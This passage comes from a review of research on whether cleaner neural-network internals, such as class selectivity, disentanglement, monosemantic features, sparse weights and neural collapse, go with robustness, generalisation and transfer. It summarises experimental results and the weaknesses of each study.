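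In small image classifiers, the effect of adversarial training on the number of effective features depended on the difficulty of the task and the capacity of the network. The number grew with two classes, sometimes doubling, but tended to shrink with ten, by as much as 60%. Narrow networks lost features, while wide ones gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 that sorted photographs into ten classes, early layers lost up to half their effective features while late layers gained up to four times as many.

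This seems to contradict Gorton and Lewis, who studied the same architecture. But their networks had to distinguish 1,000 classes, so they may have lacked room for their features, unlike the ten-class network. The two measures also differ, and neither directly records the angles between features. A network that used its features more evenly would score higher on Bereska and colleagues' measure even if no two feature directions had moved closer together. Still, Bereska and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network must give up features to become robust.

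The evidence best supports the view that adversarial training causes robustness and often produces cleaner internal structure as a side effect. In experiments on toy networks, image classifiers and a language model, changing the training changed the internal structure. When a network has limited capacity, dropping fragile features plausibly explains both the robustness and the cleaner structure. A network with spare capacity seems to become robust in some other way, perhaps by adding features that back up the ones under attack.

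The evidence that clean structure itself makes networks robust is much weaker. In toy networks, crowding features together does make attacks easier. In the image classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, the one direct attempt to reduce overlap affected only the last layer and barely helped. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports that monosemantic features are more robust to input noise, wrong training labels and unfamiliar kinds of input, but this is different from resisting an attacker. Class selectivity is also a separate property, since a unit's preference for one class doesn't show how much the feature directions overlap.

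For a buyer who wants a network that resists attack, how its developers trained it and how it performs under a test attack therefore matter more than how much its features overlap. To find out whether overlap itself affects vulnerability, researchers would have to keep a real network's features the same, change the angles between them in every layer, and then attack the network.

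## Training networks to have cleaner interiors

Researchers have deliberately altered some kinds of cleanness in networks and measured the effect on errors. They usually add a penalty to training or restrict the network's weights, and both methods have side effects. Nobody has yet altered another kind of cleanness, the angles between features, in every layer of a real network.

### Switching off selective units

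Researchers first tried to judge the value of readable units by ablation. For *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues switched off the units of image networks one after another, in random order, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels.

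The same pattern appeared without shuffling. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The five that did best on new photographs withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to losing units correlated at 0.91 with accuracy on new photographs. Heavy reliance on a few units therefore predicts errors on new inputs similar to the training data well, at least in small image networks. But it doesn't measure interpretability, since a network could rely heavily on units that nobody can interpret.

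To find out whether readable units mattered most, Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a class selectivity index. They averaged the unit's activation over all images of each class, then compared the highest class average, μ_max, with the mean for the remaining classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit that averages 0.8 for dogs and 0.2 for the other classes scores (0.8 − 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

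Switching off a highly selective unit did no more damage than switching off an unselective one. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity barely correlated with the damage (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was negative (−0.43), mostly because of the early layers. Batch normalisation, which usually helps networks generalise, lowered units' selectivity but increased the information each carried about the classes. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful.

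Ablating a selective unit shows how much the finished network depends on it, but not whether the network needed to learn such units at all, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) explain in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. Ablating units one at a time can also miss redundancy. If ten units detect dogs, removing any one of them may do almost nothing, even if the network can't recognise dogs when all ten are removed. Another team confirmed the results for single units, but selectivity looked beneficial when they removed many units together.

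### Training with a selectivity penalty

Leavitt and Morcos instead controlled selectivity during training. Their networks minimised

loss = classification error − α × (mean selectivity index)

They averaged the index within each layer and then across layers, leaving out the output layer, whose units have to be selective. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1, for example, lowering mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13. For each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points.

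The main test used ResNet18 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Without the penalty, mean selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy on new photographs was 51.6%. With the penalty at α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was back to its original level, and reducing selectivity further lowered accuracy below that level. On CIFAR-10, a similar network lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2 percentage points when it fell by a factor of roughly 20, to nearly zero.

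Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and by α = 5, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet had dropped to about 25%. The interference with learning that any extra loss term can cause can't fully explain the drop, because penalizing selectivity equally strongly did far less harm. High selectivity also limits what a layer can represent. A layer of 64 units that each respond to a single class can cover at most 64 of the 200 classes, and early layers need units for edges and textures that many classes share.

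The penalty might have only shifted selectivity from single units to combinations of units, as in the earlier example of fur and wheels. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective combinations. These were less selective in the penalised networks than in ordinary ones, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they were about equally selective, presumably because the network still had to tell the classes apart.

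This is strong evidence that image classifiers don't need class-selective units to be accurate on familiar inputs. It is weaker evidence about readability in general, because a readable unit, such as the fur detector mentioned earlier, can have a low index. If the detector averages 0.8 for five furry classes out of ten and 0 for the rest, its index is only about 0.38. A penalty on selectivity therefore discourages some readable units but not others. The 2-point gain on Tiny ImageNet may also have little to do with selectivity, since many penalties improve accuracy by making it harder for a network to memorise its training images.

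### Ordinary damage and deliberate attacks

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, used the same penalty to test two other kinds of reliability. They gave the networks photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, in varying amounts. Average accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 13.5% for the ordinary ResNet18 and 17% for a low-selectivity version, which did better on every kind of corruption.

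Part of this gain could reflect higher accuracy on undamaged photographs. An earlier workshop version of the study, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), controlled for this by dividing accuracy on corrupted photographs by accuracy on undamaged ones. By this measure, low selectivity still helped with 12 of the 15 kinds of corruption.

Adversarial attacks produced the opposite result. The less selective networks stayed ahead under very weak attacks because they were more accurate to begin with, but the more selective networks kept more of their accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. Some networks appear robust only because the slope of their error misleads the attacker, but Leavitt and Morcos found that this did not fully explain the difference. Selectivity made no difference on a set of unaltered photographs that other researchers had chosen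 because networks get them wrong.

| Change in selectivity (ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet) | Undamaged photographs | Corrupted photographs | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately lower | More accurate | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Higher | Less accurate | No better, then worse | More accurate |

The penalty also changed properties other than selectivity. In highly selective networks, small changes to the input moved the output less, and early-layer activations varied along fewer directions. Each unit's sensitivity to input changes also varied more from image to image. Leavitt and Morcos argue that units in low-selectivity networks respond more consistently, so an attacker can exploit many of them at once. Any of these side effects could explain the robustness, even if selectivity itself plays no role.

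Training for robustness also changed selectivity. Adversarial training raised it, while AugMix, which trains networks on blends of altered images, lowered it slightly. On its own, a higher number of selective units would therefore be a mildly good sign for a network's resistance to attack and a bad sign for its performance on blurred images.

### Separate coordinates for separate factors

Disentanglement should help a network handle new combinations of familiar features, an ability called compositional generalisation. If a network stores shape and colour separately and has seen red squares and blue circles, it ought to be able to handle a blue square.

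The usual way to train such representations is with a variational autoencoder. An encoder turns each image **x** into a short list of numbers **z**, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the list. A popular version, the β-VAE, minimises

reconstruction error + β × KL(q(**z**|**x**) ‖ p(**z**))

Here q(**z**|**x**) is the distribution of lists that the encoder produces for an image, and p(**z**) is a fixed distribution whose coordinates are independent. KL measures how much q differs from p. A larger β lets less information about the image through, and researchers hoped that each coordinate would then carry one factor.

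To score the result, researchers need images whose factors they know. One common score, the mutual information gap, measures how much more information the best coordinate contains about each factor than the second best. If the best coordinate contains 90% of the information needed to identify the shape and the second best contains 20%, the gap for shape is 0.7. The score is the average gap over all factors.

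Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, tested whether higher scores led to better generalisation. They used drawings of simple shapes and photographs of objects held by a robotic arm. They trained the networks on 10% of the images in each set and kept the rest, which contained only new combinations of familiar values, for testing. They then trained a simple linear model on a small number of labelled examples to predict each factor from the representation.

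Raising β tended to raise the disentanglement scores but worsened predictions on new combinations. Networks with β = 0, which were under no pressure to disentangle, did best in most cases. On the drawings, none of the four disentanglement scores correlated positively with generalisation. The layers just before or after the supposedly disentangled list also worked better as inputs to the linear model than the list itself. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the linear model with a more flexible one.

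However, β affects both how much information the list contains and how it is organised. A network with a high β may have discarded details that the linear model needed, however well it organised the rest. The study is therefore good evidence against raising β to improve generalisation, but weaker evidence about disentanglement itself. Networks that instead described each image as a sequence of discrete symbols generalised better than the disentangling networks, but a standard score for how systematically they used the symbols did not predict their generalisation well either.

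Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) trained several hundred variational autoencoders and over 1,000 classifiers, and reported that accuracy on new combinations of shape and size was generally low, often no better than guessing. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), by Schott and colleagues, reached the conclusion stated in its title. In studies from 2021 and 2022, Montero and colleagues held out combinations of varying difficulty and tested whether disentangling networks could reconstruct the images. According to *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025), by Liang, Qian and colleagues, they concluded that a network's ability to combine factors was largely independent of how disentangled it was.

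Whether disentangled representations help is still debated, according to *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which cites work in which they did help in particular settings.

One reason for the mixed results may be that factors often interact. Morning sunlight, for example, indicates a different hour in summer than in winter, so telling the time from it requires knowing the season. Montero and colleagues later found that highly disentangled models could still fail on new combinations when factors interacted, according to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026). In *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, Schwarcz (2026) built an artificial task with interacting factors and compared two ideal observers. One tracked all the hidden variables jointly, and the other updated its belief about each separately.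 The second was less accurate, and on many trials it became more confident in the wrong answer as evidence accumulated. This shows that keeping factors apart can itself cause errors, although Schwarcz's observer is a mathematical model and not a disentangled network.

### How later layers mix the factors again

Liang and colleagues removed the doubt about whether the network had separated the factors by giving each network inputs that were already perfectly separated. The inputs were a horizontal position x and a vertical position y, and the network was trained to draw a blurred dot there. Every x and every y appeared in training, but the researchers held out all the dots in a central square. A network that used the two positions independently should have been able to draw the missing dots easily.

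The networks failed across most of the square and often drew several dots. Their output for a new pair (x, y) was close to a sum of memorised training images, some with the right x and others with the right y. The networks had matched each coordinate separately but had not learned how the two together determine a position.

To find where the separation broke down, Liang and colleagues measured it in every layer. Let **a** be the change in a layer's activations when x increases slightly, and **b** the change when y does. Their score is

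1 − |**a**·**b**| / (**a**·**a** + **b**·**b**)

If **a** = (1, 0) and **b** = (0, 1), the two positions affect the layer in unrelated ways and the score is 1. If both are (1, 1), the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, the lowest possible. The score fell gradually from layer to layer, so later layers were mixing factors that had been separate in their inputs. A disentanglement score for a single layer would not show this.

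Liang and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, the network had to turn each x and y value into its own full-size picture before combining them, while a penalty kept the pictures simple. The pictures became bands aligned with the axes, and the network drew dots correctly in the held-out region. Without the penalty, the same design had the lowest error on familiar positions but the highest on new ones.

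The other remedy added pictures of stripes to the training data. Each vertical stripe showed a single x, and each horizontal stripe showed a single y. Networks trained only on stripes drew crosses in the held-out region, but adding a few dots from elsewhere in the picture to the training data was enough to make them draw dots there instead. For networks trained on dots alone, the number of images needed to reach 90% accuracy grew with the cube of the picture's width. With stripes, it grew only in proportion to the width, so doubling the width required twice as many images instead of eight times as many.

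The failed networks show that separate coordinates in one layer aren't sufficient for compositional generalisation. The remedies are encouraging, but it is hard to attribute their success to cleaner interiors alone. The networks learned from the stripes what each coordinate looks like by itself in the picture, which the original data never showed. The design with simple pictures suits a task in which every image is the intersection of a row and a column, but few real tasks have that form.

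### Features with one meaning

The most favourable results come from *Beyond Interpretability*, whose finding that monosemantic features tolerate noise was mentioned earlier in the discussion of attacks. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on unlabelled photographs to produce similar activations for altered versions of the same photograph. They obtained monosemantic features either by forbidding negative activations during this training or by running a sparse autoencoder on the trained network. They then trained a linear classifier on each set of features, with some labels deliberately wrong, and tested it on correctly labelled photographs from 100 classes.

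| Wrong labels in training | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

Learning is possible even with 90% wrong labels, because the errors are spread over 99 classes, so the right label is still the most common. The monosemantic features had a large advantage with very noisy labels but none with clean ones. They also did better on test photographs with added noise. When the researchers retrained the whole network on only a tenth of the labelled photographs, the non-negative version fitted its training examples less closely but was 3.9 percentage points more accurate on new ones.

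The paper explains the pattern with a small model in which two features, x₁ and x₂, share one unit, and the task is to tell which is larger. A polysemantic unit that outputs x₁ − x₂ separates the two classes better than a monosemantic unit that outputs only x₁, because it uses both features. However, wrong labels reduce the polysemantic unit's separation faster, and once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, the monosemantic unit separates the classes better. If this carries over to real networks, features with one meaning carry less information but are more robust to such errors.

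Sparsity, rather than monosemanticity, could explain much of the benefit. Both methods set many activations to zero, which leaves a classifier fewer ways to memorise wrong labels and may also remove small activations caused by noise. The main comparisons don't include features that are equally sparse but less consistent in meaning, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A related test on the language model Llama-2-7B-Chat has the same weakness. The researchers added a small trainable component that set negative values to zero. They measured the component's sparsity, not whether its units had single meanings. After training on a sentiment task, the model scored 3.53 on an automated measure of harmful answers, compared with 7.90 with an ordinary component (lower is better). After training on general instructions, the scores were almost the same, at 6.04 and 6.12.

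The results of *Beyond Interpretability* also seem to conflict with those of Leavitt and Morcos. *Beyond Interpretability* scores a feature as more monosemantic when a larger share of the images that activate it belong to one class, which is close to class selectivity. Yet more selective features were more robust to noise in its photographs, and equally or less robust in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments. Differences in training may explain this. Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity throughout networks that were learning from labels, while the non-negative method constrained only the final features and used labels only after those features had been learned. Selectivity may do little harm in a final layer, after earlier layers have extracted the edges and textures that classes share. But this explanation is uncertain, because Leavitt and Morcos got similar results on undamaged photographs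 when they applied their penalty only to the last three layers.

### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections between units instead of changing what the units respond to. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a network is less able to spread a concept over many units.

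To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it, holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

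One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which sets the matching closing mark. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the surviving weights individually, far more than in ordinary models. Circuits for harder tasks were less tidy, and some of their units still took part in unrelated behaviours.

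Making a model of fixed size sparser worsened its predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both its predictions and its readability. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer who chose this kind of readable model would therefore get one that makes more mistakes.

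Comparing models of equal ability avoids this problem, but it also fixes the average error in advance. Such a comparison can still show whether sparse models make different or less serious mistakes, and the limited evidence suggests that they don't. The tokens that were hard to predict were largely the same for sparse and ordinary models.

One task is to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list sits inside another. The sparse model's circuit detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar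 ability made the same mistake.

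## Class separation compared across many networks

Researchers can also measure how clearly each of many trained networks separates its classes, and check whether the networks with clearer separation make fewer mistakes. Clear separation is a somewhat useful sign of good performance on familiar inputs, but it is often a sign that a network will do poorly when reused for classes it has never seen.

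### Ranking networks that fit their training data equally well

In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) invited researchers to predict how well trained networks would do on new data. The organisers supplied eight sets of image classifiers. According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), the networks within a set differed in settings such as depth and learning rate but had roughly the same accuracy on their training images. Entrants therefore couldn't use training accuracy to predict which would do best on new images. They wrote formulas that turned a network and its training data into a single number, and the organisers tested the formulas on four sets that the entrants had not seen.

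If larger networks generalise better, a formula could do well just by detecting network size. To guard against this, the organisers scored entries on conditional mutual information, as *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) explains. This measures how much information a formula's output adds about the gap between training and test accuracy once settings such as depth are known. A score of 0 means it adds none.

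Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry, which combined two measures. One was the Davies-Bouldin index, which compares the spread of each class with the distance between classes. If Sᵢ is the typical distance of class i's activations from their centre, and Mᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of classes i and j, the index averages

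(Sᵢ + Sⱼ) / Mᵢⱼ

over the classes. Two classes with a spread of 1 and centres 4 apart score 0.5, and moving the centres 8 apart lowers the score to 0.25. Lower is tidier. Doubling every activation leaves the index unchanged, which makes it easier to compare networks of different designs.

For the other measure, Natekar and Sharma blended pairs of training images from the same class in equal parts and calculated the network's error rate on the blends. The product of the two measures scored 44.0, 12.6, 9.2 and 25.9 on the four final sets.

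These scores don't isolate the contribution of class separation, because the blending test doesn't examine the network's internals and Natekar and Sharma had only limited access to the final sets. They did test the measures separately on two public sets.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Davies-Bouldin index, first layer | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Davies-Bouldin index, third layer from the end | 25.2 | 22.2 |
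| Errors on blended images | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| Product of the two measures | 0.0 | 32.1 |

The index worked much better in a late layer, but choosing that layer required knowledge of the networks' design. Natekar and Sharma avoided the layer just before the output because they thought the classes there might be well separated whether or not the network generalised. The winning product gave no information about the CIFAR-10 networks. I read this as evidence that class separation carries some information about errors on familiar inputs, but not in every layer or for every set of networks.

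A later method, from *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021), didn't use internal structure. It trained an image generator on each training set, used it to produce labelled artificial images, and compared each network's accuracy on these with its training accuracy. *Input margins can predict generalization too* describes accuracy on such images as very predictive of generalisation, but notes that the method doesn't connect generalisation to any characteristic of the network.

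### When each class shrinks to a point

If training continues after a classifier has learned nearly all its training images, its activations often approach a regular pattern that Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 and called neural collapse. The activations of each class shrink towards their average, and the averages move to equal distances from one another, so three classes would sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The output weights for each class line up with that class's average, and the network ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest to the image's activations.

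Collapse is common in networks that generalise well, but *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) found that networks can generalise without it. The paper argues that flatness is more directly linked to generalisation, and that collapse is one way to reach flatness. A network is flat, roughly, when small changes to its weights barely raise its error.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) examines how collapse affects detection and transfer when a network is given images from new classes. Detection means recognising that an image doesn't belong to any class the network was trained on. Transfer means that a new classifier, trained on the frozen network's activations, can learn to name the new classes. Transfer therefore tests how useful the network's features are, without using the network's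 own answers.

Harun and colleagues trained a network called VGG17 on 100 classes of photographs. Its more collapsed layers were better at detection (a correlation of 0.77) and worse at transfer (−0.60). Because layers differ in many ways besides collapse, they also tried to control collapse. They trained the main part of the network with a penalty for placing activations too close together, then attached two extra layers after it, with fixed weights that encouraged collapse.

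| Network or part | Spread within classes (lower = more collapsed) | Transfer errors | New-class images accepted as familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main part, collapse discouraged | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| Extra layers, collapse encouraged | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary VGG17 | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |

The error rates are averages over eight sets of new images, and the detection threshold in each case accepted 95% of familiar images. With both parts in use, the modified network made slightly more errors on familiar images than the ordinary one (12.6% against 12.2%).

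The comparison between the two parts supports the trade-off, but collapse alone can't explain how well a network detects unfamiliar images. The ordinary network was more collapsed than the main part of the modified one, yet it was worse at detection. Even the best detector missed nearly two thirds of the unfamiliar images.

Another experiment supports the claim about transfer. Replacing batch normalisation with a method that treats each image separately weakened collapse in the main part of the network and cut transfer errors from 52.0% to 41.9%, with almost no effect on familiar images. But Harun and colleagues point out that batch normalisation works poorly on new data because its statistics come from the old data, so the change may have helped for that reason too.

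*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) cites evidence that networks transfer better when the new classes, those of the target dataset, are compact and well separated. The paper argues that these classes need to be compact only along the directions that matter for the decision, so a network can transfer well even if its classes vary a lot in other directions.

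### Measuring how a class is compressed

Neural collapse lumps together several ways in which a class can be tidy. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, separate them. They treat the activations of each class as a cloud of points and give most weight to the points that matter for telling the classes apart. They then calculate three quantities:

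- Effective dimension, D, is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud varies.
- Effective radius, R, is the size of that variation relative to the cloud's centre.
- Effective utility, Ψ, runs from 0 to 1 and records how efficiently the network's compression of the clouds helps to separate them. Squeezing the clouds down to points pushes it towards 0.

To define separability, they project the clouds onto fewer and fewer randomly chosen dimensions. The result, N, is the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary can still separate the classes at least half the time. For P classes,

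N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

A smaller N means the classes are easier to separate. With two classes, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is 20/1.8, or about 11. Halving the dimension lowers N to about 5.6, and halving the radius instead lowers it to about 4.4.

Chou and colleagues trained networks of five main designs on CIFAR-10, using four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay, three random starting points and two training methods. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and scored between 88% and 95% on new images. To measure transfer, the researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise the 100 different classes of CIFAR-100.

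Networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed greatly in transfer, and those with higher effective dimension transferred better. In a conference poster, Chou and colleagues report correlations between effective dimension and transfer of 0.68 to 0.95, depending on the design. The correlations for CIFAR-10 accuracy were 0.12 to 0.76, and in some other settings more accurate networks transferred worse. Higher utility also predicted better transfer. The standard measure of collapse was a less dependable predictor, and its correlation with transfer was positive for some designs and negative for others.

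Lower dimension, smaller radius and higher utility all make classes easier to separate, but lower dimension went with worse transfer, while the other two usually went with better transfer. This suggests that the harm comes from losing directions of variation within a class. Compactness relative to the distance from other classes may do no harm if the points in a class still vary in many directions.

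The result also has two limits. Networks with random, untrained weights have very high dimension but generalise poorly, so high dimension is a good sign only among networks that have learned their task about equally well. And when CIFAR-10 photographs were corrupted with noise, fog or other effects but the classes stayed the same, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of how well a network coped, though not a perfect one.

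### Choosing between two versions of a network

Chou and colleagues next applied their measures to 20 designs from the public library of PyTorch, a software package for building networks. The library offers two sets of trained weights for each design. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Most users would presumably choose the newer set for that reason.

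The newer weights often transfer less well to other tasks. For one RegNet network, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% with the older weights to 79.7% with the newer ones, while effective dimension fell from 11.4 to 9.2. The accuracy of a new classifier trained on the frozen network to recognise car models fell from 54.0% to 40.5%.

The prediction rule selected the version with both clearly higher dimension and clearly higher utility, and made no prediction if neither version had both. It selected the older weights for 14 designs and the newer weights for one. Chou and colleagues tested these predictions on nine datasets, including flowers, food, aircraft and skin lesions, and report that 92 of 126 were right (73%). Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

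The 126 comparisons cover only 14 of the 15 designs. The poster includes the missing design, for which the rule was right on five of nine datasets. Adding it makes the rule right in 97 of 135 comparisons, or 72%, so the omission hardly changes the result.

Always choosing the older weights is a simpler rule and a stronger competitor to the geometric one. Higher accuracy is the wrong guide 63% of the time, so the less accurate weights are usually the right choice. According to the paper's results, always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The geometric rule was right in seven more, and that whole advantage came from WideResNet, where it favoured the newer weights and was right on eight of nine datasets. This counts in its favour because nothing else in the data would have suggested an exception there, although the evidence comes from only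 one design.

The comparisons also aren't independent, because eight of the 14 designs belong to the RegNet family. The rule did poorly on the three vision transformers, with 12 correct predictions out of 27. Several other geometric measures, alone or in pairs, scored between 62% and 76%, so the success isn't unique to dimension and utility.

The better version's advantage also depended on keeping the network frozen. When Chou and colleagues retrained whole networks on flowers and cars, both versions ended with similar accuracy, although networks that started from the older weights sometimes learned faster.

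### Why a tidy network may be over-specialised

A classifier that only has to distinguish dogs from cars can give every dog the same activations and still make no mistakes, but those activations can't then be used to distinguish poodles from huskies. If a network's activations for dogs still vary with coat, ear shape and size, the dogs form a looser cluster, but a new classifier can use that variation to distinguish breeds.

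Chou and colleagues connect this to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them might fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Low dimension and low utility would fit a network that depends on a few such features. But Chou and colleagues didn't check which features their networks used, and they say the theory behind over-specialisation still needs work.

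Training methods are the most obvious confounder. The newer PyTorch weights come from different recipes, often with altered images or with label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence in the labels. Harun and colleagues cite evidence that label smoothing strengthens neural collapse. Label smoothing could therefore raise ImageNet accuracy, tighten the classes and damage transfer, without the tightening causing the damage. To test this, researchers would have to train many networks with one recipe and change only the dimension of the classes. Chou and colleagues propose such interventions as future work.

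Earlier work that Harun and colleagues cite found that the number of classes, the image resolution and the use of altered images in the training data also influence how far the layers before the last one collapse. Another study, which Chou and colleagues cite, found that collapse can carry over to new classes when a network has trained on enough classes with enough examples. A network trained on ten classes may therefore perform quite differently on new classes from one trained on 1,000, even if both show the same degree of collapse.

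### Separating paths instead of activations

The distance between activations can be misleading in another way. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) studied the connections between units. They multiplied each activation by the weight of the connection it passes through, and counted the connection as significant if the result was large relative to the receiving unit's total input. For each class, they recorded how often each connection was significant. A connection that is significant for 90% of dogs and 10% of cars separates the two classes well, while one that is significant for half of each doesn't separate them. They measured the difference between classes with KL divergence, which β-VAEs also use to compare distributions.

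The test used InceptionV3, an image classifier, in three states: untrained, trained to memorise ImageNet with shuffled labels, and trained with the true labels.

| InceptionV3 | Path separation | Distance between activations, different classes | Distance between activations, same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.008 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.012 | 29.6 | 29.3 |
| True labels | 0.365 | 15.7 | 15.5 |

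The network that learned something general has higher path separation than the memorising network, even though its activations for different classes are closer together. In two other classifiers, training on true labels raised path separation while reducing the distance between the activations of different classes.

The memorising network ranks first partly because its activations are more widely scattered. Dividing the distance between classes by the distance within them removes that lead, but the resulting ratios don't usefully distinguish the networks. They are about 1.01 or 1.02 for all three versions of InceptionV3.

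Khaitan and Banerjee downloaded the version with true labels but trained the one with shuffled labels themselves, so other differences in training could have contributed to the result. In a smaller experiment that avoids this problem, they trained a reduced version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with each set of labels. Its path separation was 0.282 with true labels and 0.012 with shuffled ones.

Khaitan and Banerjee propose path separation as a measure of robustness. In the InceptionV3 trained on true labels, it fell from 0.365 to 0.064 for drawings and other stylised images of ImageNet classes, which is consistent with their proposal. But an ordinary accuracy test would be enough to show that a network that has memorised shuffled labels is useless on new photographs. Khaitan and Banerjee didn't test whether path separation can rank several good networks by how much accuracy they lose on unfamiliar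 images, which a buyer would need to know.

### Readable units and accurate networks

A computer can calculate class separation and path separation without anyone understanding the network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured whether people can understand single units and compared the results with the networks' accuracy.

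The researchers randomly chose about 84 units from each of nine vision models. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to say which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks.

The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Readability showed no relationship with accuracy when the example images were photographs, but it seemed to fall as accuracy rose when they were artificial images designed to activate the unit. No model was easier to read than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. In the selectivity experiments, by contrast, forcing units to prefer one class lowered accuracy.

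Even the 80% score overstates how interpretable the models are, because the new images in the main test were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme images for two of the models, scores dropped sharply, and with artificial examples they fell almost to chance.

Participants could also succeed without understanding the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating examples with images that revealed little about the unit. Participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably because they could rule out one image using the weakly activating examples. ResNet-50 had scored slightly higher in the original study, 83% to the transformer's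 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline from the repeated test.

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the human participants with a program that judges how similar the images look. According to the companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the program's scores correlate well with human results and reproduce the 2023 ranking of the nine models. For those models, the automated study therefore gives no more reason than the human study did to expect accurate networks to be readable. Because its scores match the original human ranking, they may also share that ranking's bias. According to Colin and colleagues, the differences between models in the automated study came mainly from a minority of very unreadable units, which Zimmermann and colleagues linked to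 superposition.

Colin and colleagues designed a test without the shortcut. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in six vision transformers, showed participants examples of each feature, and asked them to click on the part of a new photograph where the feature would be active. Other participants described features in words. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

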